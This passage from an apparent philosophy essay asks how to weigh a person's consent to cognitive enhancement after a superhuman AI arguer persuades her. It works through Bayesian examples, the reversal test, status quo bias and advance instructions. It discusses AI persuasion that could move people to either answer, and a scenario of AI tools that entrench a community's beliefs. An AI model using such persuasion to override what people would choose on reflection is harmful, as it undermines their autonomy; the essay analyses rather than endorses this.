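The observer should therefore read the transcript to see what changed Ines's mind. Suppose that when a debate turns on a fact she can check, she says yes 75% of the time if H is true and 25% if it is false. When it turns on what she should care about, she says yes 60% of the time whether or not H is true. A yes then raises the probability of H from 40% to 67% in the first case and leaves it at 40% in the second. An observer who knows only that she said yes, and considers the two cases equally likely, should move to 51%.

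If Ines says yes because she no longer expects the treatment to dull her emotions, she has dropped a belief that a very capable opponent had every reason to defend, and an idealized Ines would probably drop it too. Her yes is then good evidence for H if that fear was her main reason for refusing. But if she says yes because she no longer sees outgrowing a friend as a loss, the observer can't easily tell whether she has discovered what she cares about or was only persuaded by better wording.

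The clinic could make this easier to judge by asking for her answer twice, once after the arguers have agreed on the facts and again after the debate. If she already accepts the first time, the observer can give her answer much of the weight it would deserve after a debate about facts. If she changes her answer only during the argument about friendship, the observer should stay close to the estimate that the facts alone supported.

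## What a failed test means for the refusal

If Ines's yes fails a symmetry test, the probability of H, the hypothesis that her idealized preference is to accept, goes back to about 40%. The failed test doesn't show that she was right to refuse, because it only removes the support her yes gave to H and adds no evidence against H.

The observer also shouldn't treat her original refusal as new evidence, because the 40% already reflects it. Suppose the observer would have said 50% before learning her answer, and that people like her refuse 60% of the time if H is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Learning that she refused lowers the estimate to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40. An observer who discards her yes and then counts the refusal a second time would wrongly lower the estimate to 31%.

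The observer should discount a refusal in the same way if the same AI had strengthened it. If a group opposed to enhancement had hired the AI, Ines might have gone from mildly against the treatment to adamantly against it in one evening. If the AI gets that result 95% of the time when H is false and 90% when it is true, the observer's estimate of H falls only from 40% to 39%. The observer should ignore her new certainty and give her original, milder refusal the same weight as before.

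### Letting the refusal stand

Ines now wants the treatment, so the clinic still has to decide whether to give it to her. One reason to hold off is that she refused before any superhuman arguer had tried to persuade her. Her yes is also sincere, and turning her away would override what she wants now. But the clinic chose which answer its AI would argue for, so acting on her yes comes close to acting on the clinic's own choice. By the same reasoning, if she had been willing at first and the AI had talked her into refusing, her original willingness would deserve respect.

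Irreversibility, on the other hand, always favours waiting. If the clinic wrongly waits, it can treat her later, but if it wrongly treats her, it can't undo the treatment. Suppose the treatment would make her life better by 10 units if H is true and worse by 10 if H is false. Treating her tonight has an expected value of (0.40 × 10) − (0.60 × 10) = −2, and never treating her has a value of 0. Now suppose that better evidence will arrive in a year. It will favour acceptance 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and the delay will cost her 1 unit if H is true. The value of waiting, and treating her only if the evidence favours it, is

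(0.40 × 0.80 × 9) − (0.60 × 0.20 × 10) = 1.68

Waiting is the best option here only because the evidence is coming. If no new evidence arrived during the year, waiting would be no better than never treating her. If the observer had been 90% sure of H, treating her tonight would be worth 8 units and waiting only about 6.3. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* makes the related point that, when society decides whether to permit enhancement, the benefits lost by holding back could count as a risk.

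### Would Ines also refuse to become less intelligent?

Perhaps Ines prefers her present mind only because it is the one she has. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs, and they suspect that it explains much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement. In one of their examples, researchers offered two groups of California electricity customers the same six combinations of reliability and price. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In that group, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. *Status quo bias impedes active travel policy* (2023) reported that people rated the same town layout worse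 when it was proposed than when it was already in place.

The reversal test applies when people think that changing a parameter, such as intelligence, in one direction would have bad overall consequences. They should then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, the burden is on them to explain why changing the parameter can't improve our position. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The reasoning is that intelligence can take a wide range of values, and from most of them a small step in one direction or the other would be an improvement, so it would be surprising if the present level were one of the few exceptions.

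Bostrom and Ord focused mainly on consequences for society, but they thought the test also applied to individuals' decisions about their own good. Ines would surely turn down a safe treatment that made her less intelligent, so she has to explain why her present level suits her better than a higher or a lower one. She might say that her friendships developed between people with similar minds, and that a change in either direction would strain them. That would explain why the best level for her is close to the one she has. Bostrom and Ord would call the strain a transition cost, and they warn that such costs are easy to overstate because they occur only once, while the benefits are permanent.

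The size of the change also helps Ines's case. The clinic is offering to raise her abilities well above their present level, and Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. It would be fairer to ask Ines whether she would accept a small enhancement. If she would, she doesn't think her present mind is ideal, and she objects to the size of the enhancement. The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement in particular. He argues that it would change our values, and that we have reason to resist this now even if we wouldn't mind the change afterwards.

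Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test for people who think that increasing a parameter and decreasing it would both have bad overall consequences. They first imagine that some natural factor is about to raise or lower the parameter, and ask whether we should intervene to cancel the change. If so, they imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If it would not, there is a strong prima facie case for making the intervention even without the natural factor.

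To apply this to Ines, suppose a toxin is about to take away as much of her memory and reasoning as the treatment would add. Nobody can remove the toxin, but the treatment would exactly cancel its effect, so she accepts the treatment. Ten years later, her body starts to clear the toxin. If she does nothing, she will gradually acquire the enhanced mind she refuses today. To stay as she is, she would have to take a drug that dulls her mind. If she wouldn't take the drug, it is hard to see why she should refuse the enhancement today.

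Ines could say that she would take the drug, if it were painless, to keep her friendships as they are. Most people would find that odd, but it is consistent. She could say that letting her mind recover is different from having a clinic alter it. Bostrom and Ord accept that such a distinction might matter morally, because their tests cover only consequences. She could also point out that when the toxin clears, she will have lived with the treatment for ten years and will know that it did her no harm, whereas today she would be taking that risk. This reply fails if the treatment is medically safe, as Bostrom and Ord assume. Christian Weidemann has objected that the double test can confuse matters, because the practical question people face may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

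### What a biased refusal would show

Suppose Ines has no good reply, and the observer decides that she would have refused whatever her idealized preference was, just to keep things as they are. Her refusal is then no evidence about H, so the estimate goes back to 50%, where it was before the observer learned of the refusal. It should not go higher, because a biased refusal can still be right.

The reversal test is about Ines's attachment to her present state, so the result would be the same if the AI had never existed. A symmetry test is about the AI's power over her. Failing the reversal test therefore doesn't make her yes to the AI more informative, and a yes that fails a symmetry test doesn't show that her refusal was biased. An observer who finds both problems should discount both her refusal and her yes.

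A clever arguer could also use the reversal test as an argument. The toxin story is a strong argument for accepting, and an AI arguing for refusal would leave it out. Someone with no stake in the answer should therefore ask Ines these questions, preferably before she talks to the AI.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argued that Bostrom and Ord had overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that their test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. He also questioned how beneficial intelligence is. Bostrom and Ord had imagined a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level and failing to foresee literature, music and humour. Clarke replied that the enhanced tribe would probably live longer, but that he saw no good reason to think it would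 be happier. He cited evidence that people in pre-industrial societies are at least as happy as people in industrialized ones. If extra intelligence would do little to improve Ines's life, even modest drawbacks would be reason enough for her to stay as she is.

Clarke added that people have many biases, which can conflict and combine in unexpected ways, so any claim about which way they tilt a judgement overall is speculative. Hofmann suggests in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (2020) that unwarranted optimism about technology may be as strong as status quo bias, and proposes a test for it. The clinic's staff would be good candidates for that test.

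Ines might also have good reason to favour what she already has. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to regret losing his first children. Ines may similarly want to keep her old friendships and her own way of thinking even if the treatment would bring her better ones. Nebel grants that the reasons for enhancement may outweigh this one. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, argue that Cohen's view does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement and may even support enhancements that preserve valuable human features.

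Nebel also doubts that full information would remove status quo bias. Economists have found the bias even in people who seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about what they already had. So even if Ines's refusal is biased, an idealized Ines might share the bias and agree with the refusal, wanting the actual Ines to keep her present mind partly because it is her present mind. Nebel points out that to stipulate that idealization removes the bias is to assume, without showing why, that the bias is irrational.

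### Refusals that other people produced

Ines's parents, teachers and friends helped to produce her refusal, and their influence is not better than the AI's just because it came earlier. It may therefore seem inconsistent to respect her refusal while discounting the AI's influence. Suppose she grew up in a community that taught her never to alter her brain, and that nearly everyone raised there refuses enhancement, whatever they would want on reflection. Her refusal would then be about as uninformative as her agreement, and an observer who had not allowed for this should raise the estimate from 40% back to about 50%.

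Most upbringings have much less power than this. Parents who want to pass on their beliefs have to compete with books, friends and the wider world, and many of their children grow up to disagree with them. If Ines has heard other views for decades and still refuses, her refusal is better evidence than one that nobody ever challenged.

AI could make communities far more powerful. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, imagines a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI replies that the members will lose their religion unless they deliberately use AI to defend it, and it recommends content filters, lessons that protect children against doubt, and monitoring systems. Some of the congregation follow this advice and keep their faith indefinitely. In the year 3000, Christian homeschoolers still meet every Wednesday and teach that the Earth is less than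 ten thousand years old.

Shlegeris disagrees with many of his acquaintances, who expect people to abandon such enclaves once they have thought carefully. If people have to choose between a belief central to their identity and the principle of believing what they would believe if they were smarter and better informed, he thinks most will keep the belief. They would be rejecting idealization, at least as a guide to what they should believe. He also thinks parents who fear the outside world will have some reason to, because much of it may consist of AI-designed manipulation.

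A refusal from such a community should be discounted as much as Ines's yes if the community's AI could have led its members to either answer. If a clinic always let these refusals stand, communities could make any refusal permanent by surrounding people with AI that defends it. But always overriding them would leave people's answers up to whichever arguer reached them next.

Wei Dai, commenting on Shlegeris's scenario, suggested having AI support people's philosophical reasoning and correct their errors. The AI would rely on a true theory of what makes such reasoning correct, so it could protect Ines from bad arguments on both sides. Nobody has such a theory yet, and Dai wants to pause AI development, presumably for decades, until someone finds one. One reply was that many people will judge any such theory by whether it contradicts their existing beliefs. Changing their minds might then require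 methods that could equally have persuaded them of many other things, which would bring back the persuade-either-way problem. Dai called this quite plausible but hoped that a good theory might appeal to nearly everyone anyway, or that people would accept it before anyone worked out which of their beliefs it contradicted.

### Facts that Ines can check

If Ines ignored everything a superhuman AI told her, she could miss corrections to ordinary mistakes. Suppose she refuses mainly because she has heard that one patient in ten develops seizures, and the AI tells her that the true figure is one in a thousand. A failed symmetry test is a reason to discount her final answer, but she can still consider a claim that she can check without relying on the AI.

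Suppose the observer doesn't know the risk either and considers the two figures equally likely. Knowing Ines, the observer thinks that if the risk is high, there is a 10% chance that her idealized preference is to accept, and if it is low, a 70% chance, which average to the original 40%. A doctor with no connection to the clinic then checks the national patient register and finds that one in a thousand patients had seizures. If the register is reliable, the observer's estimate rises to 70%, whereas Ines's yes to the AI had raised it by only one percentage point.

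A more reliable check raises the estimate further. If the clinic keeps the register itself, and there is a 40% chance that the register would show a low risk even if the true risk were high, the estimate rises only to 53%. The doctor should also look for risks that the AI didn't mention.

The clinic's claim that enhancement is irreversible is also worth checking. If patients could return to their former abilities, the argument for waiting would be much weaker.

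With other remarks, the AI tries to change what she values. It might tell her that clinging to her present mind is a kind of cowardice, or that a life without deeper understanding is only half a life. A doctor can't check either claim. If such a remark changed her answer, the observer should stay near 40%. The remark might still be wise, and Ines can think it over for as long as she likes with people she trusts.

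Many of an arguer's statements combine both kinds of claim. "Your real friends would want this for you" sounds like an appeal to her values, but it includes a prediction about particular people, and she can ask them. If they say they would be delighted, she has learned something about her friendships, but she still has to decide how much their approval should matter.

### Trials, delay and advance instructions

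In *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, Browne and Clarke (2019) recommend controlled trials in response to the fear that enhancements will go wrong. Researchers can then discover how a treatment causes harm, and perhaps how to reverse it, while only a few people are at risk. Browne and Clarke admit that some harms may be irreversible and that others may appear only when very many people have had the treatment. Ines could learn a lot about seizures from trials on other people, but much less about what she herself would want.

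She could learn more from a reversible trial of her own. If the clinic had a drug that produced part of the effect for a month, she could learn by trial and error, as Lonnie did with his drinks. But people tend to favour whatever they currently have. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had received.

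Ines may likewise want to keep the enhancement at the end of the month simply because she has it. If 90% of people would want to keep it when H is true and 80% when it is false, her wish raises the estimate only from 40% to 43%. Asking her again after a month back in her ordinary state would be a better test. If 50% would want the enhancement back when H is true and 10% when it is false, her wanting it back would raise the estimate from 40% to 77%. Even then, a month on a weaker drug may be a poor guide to a permanent and much larger change.

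The clinic could also make Ines wait, say for six months without contact with the AI. This would help if the persuasion wore off, as it mostly did in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But a superhuman arguer that expected the delay could choose arguments with lasting effects, and a view that lasts is not necessarily correct. Delay also tends to turn into refusal, because she stays unenhanced until somebody decides. The clinic should therefore set a decision date in advance and say what it will treat as a yes.

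A refuser who has not yet met the AI can also leave instructions about how to treat what she says afterwards. She might write that nobody should act on a yes until an independent doctor has checked the main facts and she has repeated her answer after three months away from the AI. This is better than an order to ignore any change of mind, which would also block a change based on a fact she had never considered.

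An advance instruction causes problems whether or not she can cancel it. If she can, the AI may persuade her to do so. If she can't, she is bound by an earlier self who knew less than she does now, and perhaps by a community that told her what to write. She could require two friends to agree before she cancels it, but then the AI has a reason to talk to them. It is also too late for Ines to write one, because anything she writes after the conversation may reflect the AI's influence.
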